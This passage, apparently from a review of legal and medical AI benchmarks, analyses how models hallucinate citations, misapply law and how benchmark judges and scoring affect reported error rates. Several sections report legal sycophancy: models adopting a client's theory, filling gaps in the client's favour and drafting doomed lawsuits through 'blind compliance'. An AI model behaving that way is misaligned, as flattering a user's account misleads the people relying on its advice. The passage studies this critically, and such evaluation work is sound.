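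A bonus dispute in DLawBench shows that a model can mention nearly all the facts of a case without resolving its legal issues. The client believed that the employer had underpaid a bonus by treating the client as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked sensible questions about the contract, the pay records and the change of job. Its memo mentioned 95% of the facts, and every claim in it had support, so a check for invented facts would have found nothing wrong. But the model treated the case as one of unpaid wages and spent much of its effort on time limits and preserving evidence. It never properly tested whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, whether the job title determined the amount, or whether a later employer was a separate company. It resolved 10% of the facts and none of the legal issues.

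The same kind of error appears when the model receives the whole case in writing. In one of the case analyses by Shi and colleagues, a buyer paid 50,000 yuan for cryptocurrency mining machines, received the wrong model and wanted the money back. The expected answer starts with whether the contract was valid, given China's restrictions on such sales. If the contract is void, the law on returning property under void contracts applies, and both sides may share the blame. The language model assumed the contract was valid and argued breach. This looks like an application failure, but the language model also wrote that no law explicitly prohibited the sale, so it may have lacked the relevant rules or failed to recall them.

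The rubric for that task gives points for reasoning only if the steps come in the right order. A model that makes one early mistake can therefore lose all the later points, even if a later step is partly right. This partly explains why scores are lower for reasoning than for facts. GPT-5.2 earned 88% of the points for identifying the facts of a case, 60% for reasoning and 49% for citing statutes. The low score for statutes fits the weak recall that CLAW found in older models.

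### Following the client's wishes

Claude's memo in the bonus dispute also accepted the client's theory of the case. Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy: the model starts from the client's account and interests and uses its legal knowledge to support them. They look for it in memos that mention many facts but resolve few. That pattern fits sycophancy, but a model that merely misunderstood the law would produce it too. One way to tell the two apart would be to present the same dispute from the other party's side and see whether the advice changed.

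When a client is withdrawn, a model can fill gaps in the client's favour. In another Chinese case, parents complained about an online post that accused them of abusing their child. They gave short, evasive replies when asked whether the post had masked the child's face or named the family, and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi-K2.6 wrote a memo stating that the accusation was false, the child was identifiable and the parents had a clear right to sue. The memo resolved none of the facts or legal issues. A careful lawyer would have listed those points as unknown, because a truthful report made to protect a child might be lawful.

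Dependent and withdrawn clients lowered the models' scores much more than adversarial clients did. Zhang and colleagues see this as a paradox because the clients who most need guidance get the worst advice. But part of the drop comes from the test's design, since a client who reveals less per reply leaves any interviewer with fewer facts after ten turns. A human lawyer could schedule another meeting.

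Sycophancy also leads to more errors on this benchmark than it would in ordinary practice, because annotators picked as the client a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected. Agreeing with such a client is usually a mistake, whereas many real clients are broadly right about their case. The benchmark is well suited to testing whether a model can correct a client, but its scores do not estimate how often a model misleads clients in general.

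Shi and colleagues found that models drafted weaker documents for plaintiffs than for defendants. GPT-5, for example, scored 61% on plaintiffs' documents and 76% on defendants'. The researchers attribute this gap to "blind compliance", in which a model drafts the lawsuit the client asks for even if the client has no standing to sue or has chosen the wrong court. This is plausible, but the plaintiffs' tasks may simply have been harder, since the two sides' documents had different rubrics and there were only 40 in total.

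### What a lay user needs

A memo that satisfies a lawyer may be of little use to the client. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pub-LawBench* that the public needs answers that are direct, understandable and ready to act on. Their example is a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks and who wants to stop paying rent. A professional answer might classify the problem as a breach of the implied warranty of habitability. It would help the tenant more to be told to send the landlord a written notice with a seven-day deadline and to pay the rent into an escrow account instead of stopping payment.

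Zheng and colleagues tested 17 models with simple prompts and no search, much as a member of the public might use them. They propose three measures of how useful an answer is. Content relevance is the share of a reference answer's key points that the model's answer includes. Legal normativity combines correct citations, consistent logic and professional terminology, weighted 2:2:1. Format usability compares a document's structure and meaning with those of a template.

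These measures only partly fit the stated aim. A tenant would benefit from a usable document and from advice that covers all the key points, but the terminology score rises with the density and variety of legal terms. The prompts also call for a "rigorous, accurate, and professional legal language style". A model could therefore lose points for explaining the law in everyday words.

The benchmark also reports conventional scores, which are even less relevant to the tenant's needs. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average, 71.8, but this combines accuracy on exam and classification questions with similarity to reference texts. On questions about statutes, Gemini 3 scored 29.4 for similarity, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 56.4. The smaller model is unlikely to have given better legal advice. The stronger model probably scored lower because its answers were longer or phrased differently.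 Pub-LawBench is more useful for learning what lay users need than for judging which model meets those needs.

### Research by legal agents

*LexAgentHallu*, from September 2026, tests agents on finding and applying the law, using 3,414 items from existing Chinese benchmarks and recent bar exams. The agents can search statutes and cases, look up the exact text of a statutory article, and search the web. A model judge checks the whole record of each attempt, including the searches and intermediate reasoning, for 27 classes of error in two layers. The first layer covers the agent's statements about the law, and the second covers how it carried out the task.

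| Layer | Group | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Authority | 4 | Citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles |
| Law | Doctrine | 6 | Calling a contract voidable when it is void |
| Law | Procedure | 5 | Giving the general limitation period as two years instead of three |
| Law | Application | 4 | Finding that a party acted in good faith when the facts show that it knew the truth |
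| Process | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Calling a contract valid and later voidable |
| Process | Memory | 1 | Forgetting what the user originally asked |
| Process | Tools | 2 | Misreading a case date of 2018 as 2008 |

The benchmark's definition of hallucination includes all of these, so it is much broader than the usual one, which covers only false or unsupported statements. An agent that omits a decisive exception, skips a step or makes a redundant search counts as hallucinating, even if everything in its answer is true.

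Two measures summarise the flags. Let h(r,s) be 1 if the judge flags error class s in attempt r, and 0 otherwise. With N attempts, hallucination frequency is

HF = (1/N) Σᵣ 1[Σₛ h(r,s) ≥ 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. HF is therefore the share of attempts with at least one flag. Hallucination density, calculated separately for each layer, is

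HD = (1/N) Σᵣ [Σₛ h(r,s) / n(r)],

where the inner sum covers the classes in that layer and n(r) is the number of them that apply to the attempt. Suppose ten classes apply to each of two attempts, and the judge flags one class in the first and six in the second. HF is 100%, because both attempts have a flag, while HD is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35.

The researchers ran five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in each of three frameworks. In ReAct, the agent alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In Plan-and-Execute, it writes a plan first. LawThinker, designed for law, adds a stage for checking what the agent has found.

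| Model and framework | HF, any error | HF, law | HF, process | HD, law | HD, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| GPT-5.4, Plan-and-Execute | 92.0% | 90.5% | 66.6% | 0.293 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% | 0.279 | 0.172 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% | 0.279 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Plan-and-Execute | 89.9% | 88.2% | 64.3% | 0.279 | 0.254 |
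| Gemini 3.1 Pro, LawThinker | 91.1% | 88.1% | 62.7% | 0.258 | 0.233 |

LawThinker's checking stage considerably reduced GPT-5.4's process errors but hardly changed its errors about the law. The agents made those legal errors even though they could look up the exact text of any article they named. Not knowing the wording therefore does not fully explain the errors, although an agent may not have looked up the right article, or any article.

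### What the 90% figure means

Leading models got nine in ten of these questions wrong, but the researchers had selected the questions for difficulty. The error rate is therefore not an estimate of how the models would do on an ordinary bar exam, let alone on the questions people usually ask. Of the 3,414 items, 1,872 are closed questions, such as multiple choice. Six models attempted each candidate question four times, and the researchers kept it only if all 24 attempts failed.

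This filter can also select faulty questions, because every model will "fail" a question with a wrong answer key. Annotators checked the keys against the law and discarded items they could not verify, which probably removed most of these. The filter is less severe for GPT-5.4 than it sounds, because the six models were mostly small (4 to 70 billion parameters, where the name gives the size) and weaker than the agents in the table.

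Selection does not explain the whole figure. The 1,542 open questions were included whether or not the six models got them wrong, yet nearly 100% of attempts at the open tasks of analysing cases and court decisions contained law errors. The rate was just over 80% on more constrained tasks, such as predicting a judgment. Long answers leave more room for mistakes, and an attempt counts as an error if it contains even one.

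For the same reason, small errors by the judge add up. If the judge wrongly flags each class 2% of the time, and these false alarms are independent, an attempt with no errors has a 0.98²⁷, or 58%, chance of passing all 27 classes. The other 42% of clean attempts would count as hallucinations. An observed rate of 90% would then correspond to a true rate of about 83%, provided the judge flagged at least one class in every faulty attempt. With false alarms at 5%, the true rate would be about 60%. Both adjustments are probably somewhat too large, because not every class applies to every question and false alarms may occur together.

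*LexAgentHallu* reports that three qualified legal experts reviewed 1,395 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86.9% of them, while agreeing with one another 95.1% of the time. They also reviewed 2,391 items in the checklists that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had generated for the judge, and agreed with 94.2%. The paper concludes that the judge is robust. It may be good enough for comparing error profiles, but a judge that differs from experts on 13% of decisions is a weak basis for a measure that a single false alarm can trigger. The published figures do not show how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed errors.

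Hallucination density is better evidence that many of the errors are real. A false alarm rate of 8% could produce a frequency of 90% even if only about 5% of attempts contained an error, but density would then be at most about 0.13. The measured density for law errors was 0.26 to 0.30, so noise could explain most of the flags only if the judge's false alarm rate were far above 8%. Most attempts at these hard items probably contain some departure from the checklist, ranging from a wrong paragraph number to a wrong conclusion.

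Frequency is also a poor way to compare models when nearly every attempt has at least one flag, because it doesn't distinguish a minor slip from a useless answer. LRAS-Qwen3-4B, a small model trained for legal research that ran only in its own search workflow, had a frequency of 92.4%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can choose the correct option on a closed question after faulty reasoning. In *LexAgentHallu*, an average of 68% of correct answers to such questions came with at least one error about the law, and 37% with at least one process error. GPT-5.4 with ReAct had the lowest rate of law errors, at 61%, and a process error rate of 8%. The small Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker had the highest process error rate, at 85%.

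GPT-5.4's 8% rate of process flags also helps test the assumption about false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged each of the eight process classes 2% of the time, about 15% of clean attempts would have a process flag. The observed rate is lower, so the judge's false-alarm rate for process errors on these questions must be nearer 1%. There is no similar limit for the 19 classes of law error. At 2% each, false alarms would affect 32% of clean answers, and correcting for them would lower the 68% to about 53%. Even then, answers with the correct option would often contain an error about the law.

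Choosing hard questions also raises this rate. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options and guesses whenever it cannot work out the answer. If it can work out 80% of the questions on an ordinary exam, it will guess another 5% correctly, so about one in 17 of its correct answers will be lucky. If it can work out only 20% of a harder set, it will guess another 20% correctly, so half of its correct answers will be lucky. The model's reasoning is just as sound on questions where it has learned the relevant law, but the harder set contains fewer of them.

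*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, found that the quality of an answer's reasoning and the correctness of its outcome rarely diverge. It distinguishes answers based on the wrong norm from answers that apply the law too superficially. This is useful because the first error may come from missing knowledge, failed recall or a misreading of the case, while the second is closer to a failure to apply the law properly. The two benchmarks cover different legal systems and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But the Chinese benchmark's 68% figure depends on unusually hard questions and on counting an answer as flawed after a single flag, and both choices make correct answers with flawed reasoning look more common. Running the same judge on an unfiltered bar exam would show how much of the 68% remains.

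## Finding and citing American case law

American courts generally follow earlier decisions, so lawyers support their arguments by citing cases. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from 2023 with questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote an opinion or what the court held. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was inconsistent with the facts of the case. For nine of the fourteen tasks, the researchers compared the answers with court records. For the other five, they asked each question twice and counted contradictions, which gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate because a model can repeat the same mistake. The rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve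 documents from legal databases. The researchers checked the answers to 202 questions by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, without access to documents, hallucinated more often.

The two sets of rates are not comparable. Many randomly chosen cases are obscure, whereas Magesh and colleagues mostly asked questions a lawyer might research. Their definition of a hallucination is also stricter about sources. If a model correctly said that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, they would count the answer as a hallucination. Neither study counts a refusal as a hallucination, so a tool can lower its rate by answering fewer questions. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI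 gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately.

### Research with search tools

Models can now search for cases while they work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen general-purpose models as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and read documents in full. The models were released between February and June 2026, so the test does not cover the newest models of late 2026. Each question had a three-hour limit, but 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

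Practising attorneys wrote the 413 questions, along with a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric for each. In one question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The lease requires the haulage company to keep paying regardless of any defence. The question is whether the haulage company can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

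Under the benchmark's all-pass grading, an answer is correct only if it meets every point in the rubric and every authority it cites passes a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. Its lead over GPT-5.5, at 40.0%, could be due to chance. The table shows results for seven of the thirteen models, including the share of rubric points each earned under partial credit.

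| Model | Fully correct, with tools | Points earned, with tools | Fully correct, no tools | Points earned, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% | 4.1% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 48.4% |
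| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 42.6% |

All-pass grading turns a fairly high success rate on individual criteria into a low one for whole answers. The median rubric in this benchmark has nine criteria. If a model met each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all nine only 23% of the time (0.85⁹). Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 85% of the points but met every criterion in much more than 23% of its answers, so its misses must have been concentrated in some of the answers.

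The attorneys who wrote each rubric judged every criterion necessary for a correct answer. This standard is reasonable for legal research, since an answer that misses an exception can be wrong in practice. But the score also depends on how many points the attorneys considered essential. Across all models, 41.8% of answers passed when the rubric had six or fewer criteria, and 15.2% passed when it had thirteen or more. Questions with long rubrics may also be harder, so rubric length probably explains only part of this difference.

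One model, GPT-5.4, graded all the answers. In a check on 341 rubric items, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4%, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority verdict varies less than one attorney's opinion. The judge failed about one in ten of the items that the attorneys had passed. As in *LexAgentHallu*, such mistakes can add up over a whole answer, but in a check of only 45 whole answers, the judge and the attorneys still agreed on 86.7%, with a standard error of 5 points.

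### How the research fails

Averaged over the thirteen models, 27.2% of answers were fully correct. Another 29.5% missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. About 39% missed only lower-weighted criteria, but many of those criteria require a specific statute, a controlling case or an interpretation of the law. The remaining 4.3% met the whole rubric and failed only because a cited link was invalid or led to something other than the named authority.

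All three answers to the trailer question received an all-pass score of zero, though they failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the points. A lawyer could probably repair Claude's answer fastest.

The share of fully correct answers also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Questions that required the model to reconcile several authorities or legal regimes had a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the others. The difference remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for rubric length and the number of sources. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average.

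More searching did not produce better research. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and was fully correct about a third as often.

Without tools, no model got more than 8.7% of the questions fully right. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the strongest models do better because they find and read authorities, not because they have memorised more law, since they lost the most without tools. But a model's loss is limited by its score with tools, so one that scored 12.6% could not have lost 34 points. Under partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 22.4 points, less than the average of 25.6, and still had the highest score without tools. It seems to both remember more law and research better than the other models.

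The models did not receive the attorneys' own list of sources in any run, so we cannot tell how often a model with tools failed to find the right authority and how often it found the authority but misapplied it.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

An American case citation gives the volume of a series of law reports, the series and the first page. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. A model can invent all of this, or it can attach a real reference to the wrong case. One citation in a model's draft named "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, where the reports actually contain *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

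In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of Princeton University counted both kinds of error in drafts from eight generations of ChatGPT. Each had been the default model for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings in which courts had found false citations. They then checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

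About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This rise is too large to be due to chance. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

The change may be partly due to which cases the models cited. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations. Newer models cited more cases per document and used less famous ones, which are harder to recall and to check. As with o3 in the Japanese bar exam study, the higher rate of false citations therefore does not prove that GPT-5.1 could recall less case law than GPT-4o, though filing its drafts unchecked would have been riskier.

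Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, used 1,000 American court opinions to test how well 21 models could produce citations without looking anything up. In one task, the model reads a legal question based on an opinion and must list the cases the court cited. The score combines the share of the model's citations that appear in the opinion with the share of the opinion's citations that the model listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100.

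That score understates how often the models named a useful case, because only authorities that the original court cited count as correct, even though a lawyer could answer the same question well with different cases. The researchers also limited answers to 400 tokens, which leaves little room when an opinion cites dozens of cases. The low scores are still good evidence that these models could not reconstruct a court's citations from memory.

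For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty, though the prompt had told the models to list citations directly. Chen and colleagues then told three small models not to guess. Llama-3.1-8B declined to give a citation in 37% of its answers and Qwen3-14B in 30%, while Mistral-7B hardly changed. None of the three became better at naming the right cases, since an instruction cannot supply a citation that the model never stored or cannot recall.

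Models score much higher when the benchmark asks them to verify a citation they are given. Chen and colleagues infer that verifying a citation is easier than producing one, but the ranking of models makes this doubtful. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.8 on checking whether a cited case was the right one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4. The small model is unlikely to know more American case law, so a model may score high on this task by tending to give the same answer.

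*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) provides better evidence that models store more than they can recite. Demir used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five holdings (the legal rules that court decisions establish) belongs to the case the passage cites. When Demir removed the passage and showed only the citation, the strongest models still chose the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by guessing. They had evidently stored something about many of the cases, so a model may fail on LegalCiteBench even when it has learned the case.

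### Real cases that do not support the claim

Searching a database for a cited case will reveal whether it exists, but not whether it says what the brief claims. Demir reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, and 933 of them involved a real authority that did not support the claim. The tracker covers only errors that someone noticed and that led to a public record. Unsupported claims are harder to spot than invented cases, so they may be more common than the count suggests.

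*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can detect such errors. It used real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, some of them altered. The easiest alterations led to an unrelated case, and the hardest led to the right case but the wrong page. The model received the passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page, and had to say whether the source supported the claim.

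Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, a passage quoted a court as saying that statements must be analysed in context, but the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly made the point.

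These are failures to use text the model was given, so missing knowledge cannot explain them. Verma found that models often accepted a page because it came from the same dispute or discussed related law. When told to check the cited page closely, GPT-4.1 caught 66% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 38%, but it also rejected 23% of the valid citations, up from 11%.

A few of the altered pages may still have supported the claim. Legal analysts agreed with the study's labels in 84% to 88% of those they reviewed, so some apparent misses may have been correct answers. A wrong page number is also a milder error than a false account of what a court decided. The experiment measures how well models check citations, so it cannot show how often they misrepresent cases in their own drafts.

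False alarms create extra work for anyone who uses a model to check citations. If a brief has 100 citations, ten of which point to the wrong page, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning performs as it did on court opinions, it would catch six of the ten errors and wrongly flag about twelve of the other ninety citations. The lawyer would have to look up about 18 citations and would still miss four errors.

Letting the checking model search does not remove this problem. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It found 84.4% of the false citations overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test set were false, and the share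 of correct flags would be lower in a brief with a smaller share of false citations.

A model may also choose a wrong authority because no right one is available. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 CaseHOLD questions with a similar one and added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose models, mostly cheaper ones available in October 2026, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. The models ran at low reasoning settings and might do better at higher ones. When Demir accepted the best model's answer only if a second model agreed, the share of questions with a wrong holding fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

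### What web search fixes

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without web search on legal questions, most of them from the set that Magesh and colleagues had used. Each conversation had three turns, and the model had to cite sources for its factual claims. A model judge looked up a sample of the claims and counted each one as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the content.

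Search lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 44.8% to 33.0%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both models date from late 2025.

The study's questions about research papers help explain why. On those questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan, Delsad and colleagues do not give this breakdown for law, but the same pattern seems likely, since a model can use search to confirm that a case exists without reading the opinion. They compared their judge with human annotators only on claims about research papers, so the exact rates for law are less certain.

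Retrieval also has difficulties specific to law. Magesh and colleagues explain that two passages can look alike even though they come from different states or periods, and only one may apply. When they asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it gave a wrong answer based on a real case that had not been overturned. The link to the case worked, but the case described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

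A retrieval system may also return a document when it should return nothing. Magesh and colleagues asked the same tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It returned a real but obscure case decided by another judge. Retrieval found an irrelevant document, and the model used it to support the question's false premise.

Tools made a much larger difference in Legal Research Bench, where they raised the average share of fully correct answers by 22.5 points. The two results are compatible because Legal Research Bench scores answers on whether they are complete and include the required authorities, and search helps a model find material it would otherwise leave out. HalluHard measures the share of cited claims that are unsupported, which can be just as high in a longer answer with more sources. The agents in Legal Research Bench also used newer models and a case-law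 database with the full text of opinions.

### Do general-purpose models trail legal tools?

In early tests, GPT-4 hallucinated more than specialist products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, but it answered without looking anything up, while the products searched large legal databases. According to Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's research tool appeared to run on GPT-4 itself. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the effect of access to documents than for special legal ability in the underlying model.

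Further training on legal texts has not solved the problem either. SaulLM-54B, a model trained for law, scored 75.6 at finding errors in citations, the highest of the 21 models in LegalCiteBench. But it scored 3.8 at listing the authorities a court had cited, below several general-purpose models. Medical models likewise had no general advantage in Lee and colleagues' test on unusual patients.

Vals AI, the company that later built Legal Research Bench, compared then-current products more directly in October 2025. ChatGPT came close to the specialist legal research tools, and both were more accurate than lawyers. This is the strongest evidence here that a general-purpose model with search can perform nearly as well as a legal product. But the comparison is more than a year old, and Legal Research Bench can't show whether the gap has changed because it included no specialist tools.

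Legal products may still have an advantage because they have access to more legal documents. Liu and colleagues found that restricted access to legal data limited even their best checking agent. Commercial databases also track whether later courts have overruled or criticised a case. A general-purpose model without that information can search for later decisions, but it may miss one.

### How AI can beat lawyers and still make many errors

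Legal Research Bench, the Vals comparison with lawyers, and a 2026 study in which law professors preferred answers written by AI measure different things. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the best score on Legal Research Bench, 42.9%, and the results of the other two studies.

Legal Research Bench has no score for lawyers working under the same conditions. The attorneys who wrote it spent about four hours on each question and had a colleague review the result, so the reference answers are better than what a client would usually get from one lawyer in an afternoon. A comparison with lawyers would show who does better, but both could still make many mistakes. For example, if lawyers were fully correct on 30% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.8 would be ahead of them and still fail more than half the time.

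Preferences leave even more room for error. If an AI answer covers eight of nine essential points and a human answer covers six, a professor would reasonably prefer the AI answer, but all-pass grading would fail both. Presentation could also affect preferences, since some readers may take length and clear headings as signs of careful research. In Legal Research Bench, the attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words. Most models wrote far more, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging about 2,320.

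Reviewers also cannot see everything that is wrong with an answer. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors that are present in a document, such as an invented case, from omissions, such as a controlling case that the model never found. A reader can check the first kind against a database but has to redo the research to find the second. A professor who knows the field may notice an omission from memory, but a person without a lawyer probably will not.

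Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires people who use AI to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review the result carefully. Williams argues that these users have little evidence to help them do this, because existing studies test particular tools at one moment, use different methods and rarely measure how likely a reader is to catch an error. The rule also covers people who represent themselves, who are the least able to run their own tests.

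### Grading legal warrant

A citation can be real, relevant and accurately quoted and still lead to bad advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The federal rules set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule would pass a test for invented authorities, and most tests of relevance, but give the wrong deadline.

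One proposal is to grade legal warrant, a relation between a claim, an authority and the legal context, which includes the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal force that the answer gives it. The last condition matters because a dissenting judge's opinion may state a rule clearly without making it law.

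Graders would first pick out the claims that could change what a person does, such as a deadline or a right to compensation. They would link each claim to its authority and record whether the support is direct, partial or absent, or whether the law is unsettled. They would separately grade how the system handled information it lacked. If a user does not identify the other party, a good answer might give both appeal deadlines and ask who the other party is. Refusing to discuss deadlines would avoid a false claim but withhold information that the law supports.

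Labeling errors this way would separate problems that a single hallucination rate combines: inventing a case, giving an outdated standard, as in the *Casey* answer, and citing a source that does not support the claim, as with the casino page. The labels would help a developer decide whether to improve the search, the handling of dates or the model's reading of sources, but they would not by themselves show what the model had stored.

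Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that using this method for a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, and difficult areas could take longer. They tried the labels on six questions with 18 answers that they had written themselves. This test shows that graders can apply the labels, but not how often real systems make each error.

The proposal also overlaps with existing tests such as Legal Research Bench, which already sets a date for questions where the law may change and requires particular authorities. The benchmark's graders could add warrant labels to the thirteen models' answers and see whether the ranking or the main types of failure changed. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their case would be weaker if such labels rarely made a difference.

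## Medical examination questions and altered versions of them

Most early tests of medical knowledge in language models used multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The best-known set, MedQA, has questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take before they can practise. The original collection also has Chinese-language questions, and researchers often call the American part MedQA-USMLE.

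In an invented example of the format, a mother brings in her healthy three-day-old son because he has small white and yellow bumps on blotchy red skin over his chest and back. He feeds well and has no fever. The model must choose the best next step from oral antibiotics, a steroid cream, reassurance and a skin biopsy. The answer is reassurance, because this is erythema toxicum, a common newborn rash that clears by itself. The model has to recognise the rash from its description alone and know that it needs no treatment.

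In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) still used MedQA as a source of difficult questions for models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. MedQA now leaves little room to measure further improvement. In a June 2026 study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of 500 MedQA questions correctly. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100%, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

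### What a near-perfect score can hide

MedQA has been public for years, so its questions and answers have probably ended up in the training data of most current models, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can recognise a question instead of working it out, and its score doesn't show which it did. Researchers can address this by writing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that lets researchers regenerate the questions, but someone has to check the answer key for every new set.

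Answer keys can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when guidelines change. If 5 of 500 answers in a key were wrong, a model that always chose the medically correct option would score 99%. To score 100%, it would have to make the same five mistakes as the key. If each of those five questions had four options and the model picked at random among the three medically incorrect ones, it would match the key on all five only about 0.4% of the time (1 in 3⁵). A perfect score would therefore suggest that the model had learned the key, or the same outdated medicine as the person who wrote it.

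Darwin's 100% may mean that the answer keys are correct. But unless physicians have confirmed every key, it is not clearly better evidence of medical knowledge than a score of 98% or 99%. For the same reason, some of Gemini's 13 answers marked wrong may have been right.

An exam also covers only part of medicine. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that near-perfect exam scores are a poor guide to clinical practice, which includes writing notes and explaining things to patients. The correct answer can also depend on the country. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on the rules that Australian clinicians must follow. The models' results varied widely, and most of their errors disappeared when the prompt contained the rule, which suggests that the models either didn't know the rule or failed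 to recall it.

Some of the wrong answers about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health gave the rule for the general population, an older rule or another country's rule. A high score on American questions would not reveal such mistakes. A key weakness of the Australian benchmark is that one general practitioner wrote all its answers and nobody has yet reviewed them independently.

### Replacing the right answer

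A model may also get a question right by using cues in the options. Researchers test for this, and for memorised answers, by altering a question in a way that should not stop someone who understands the medicine from answering correctly. The table shows three such alterations to the question about the rash.

| Option | Original | Right option replaced | Options reordered | Wrong options replaced |
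|---|---|---|---|---|
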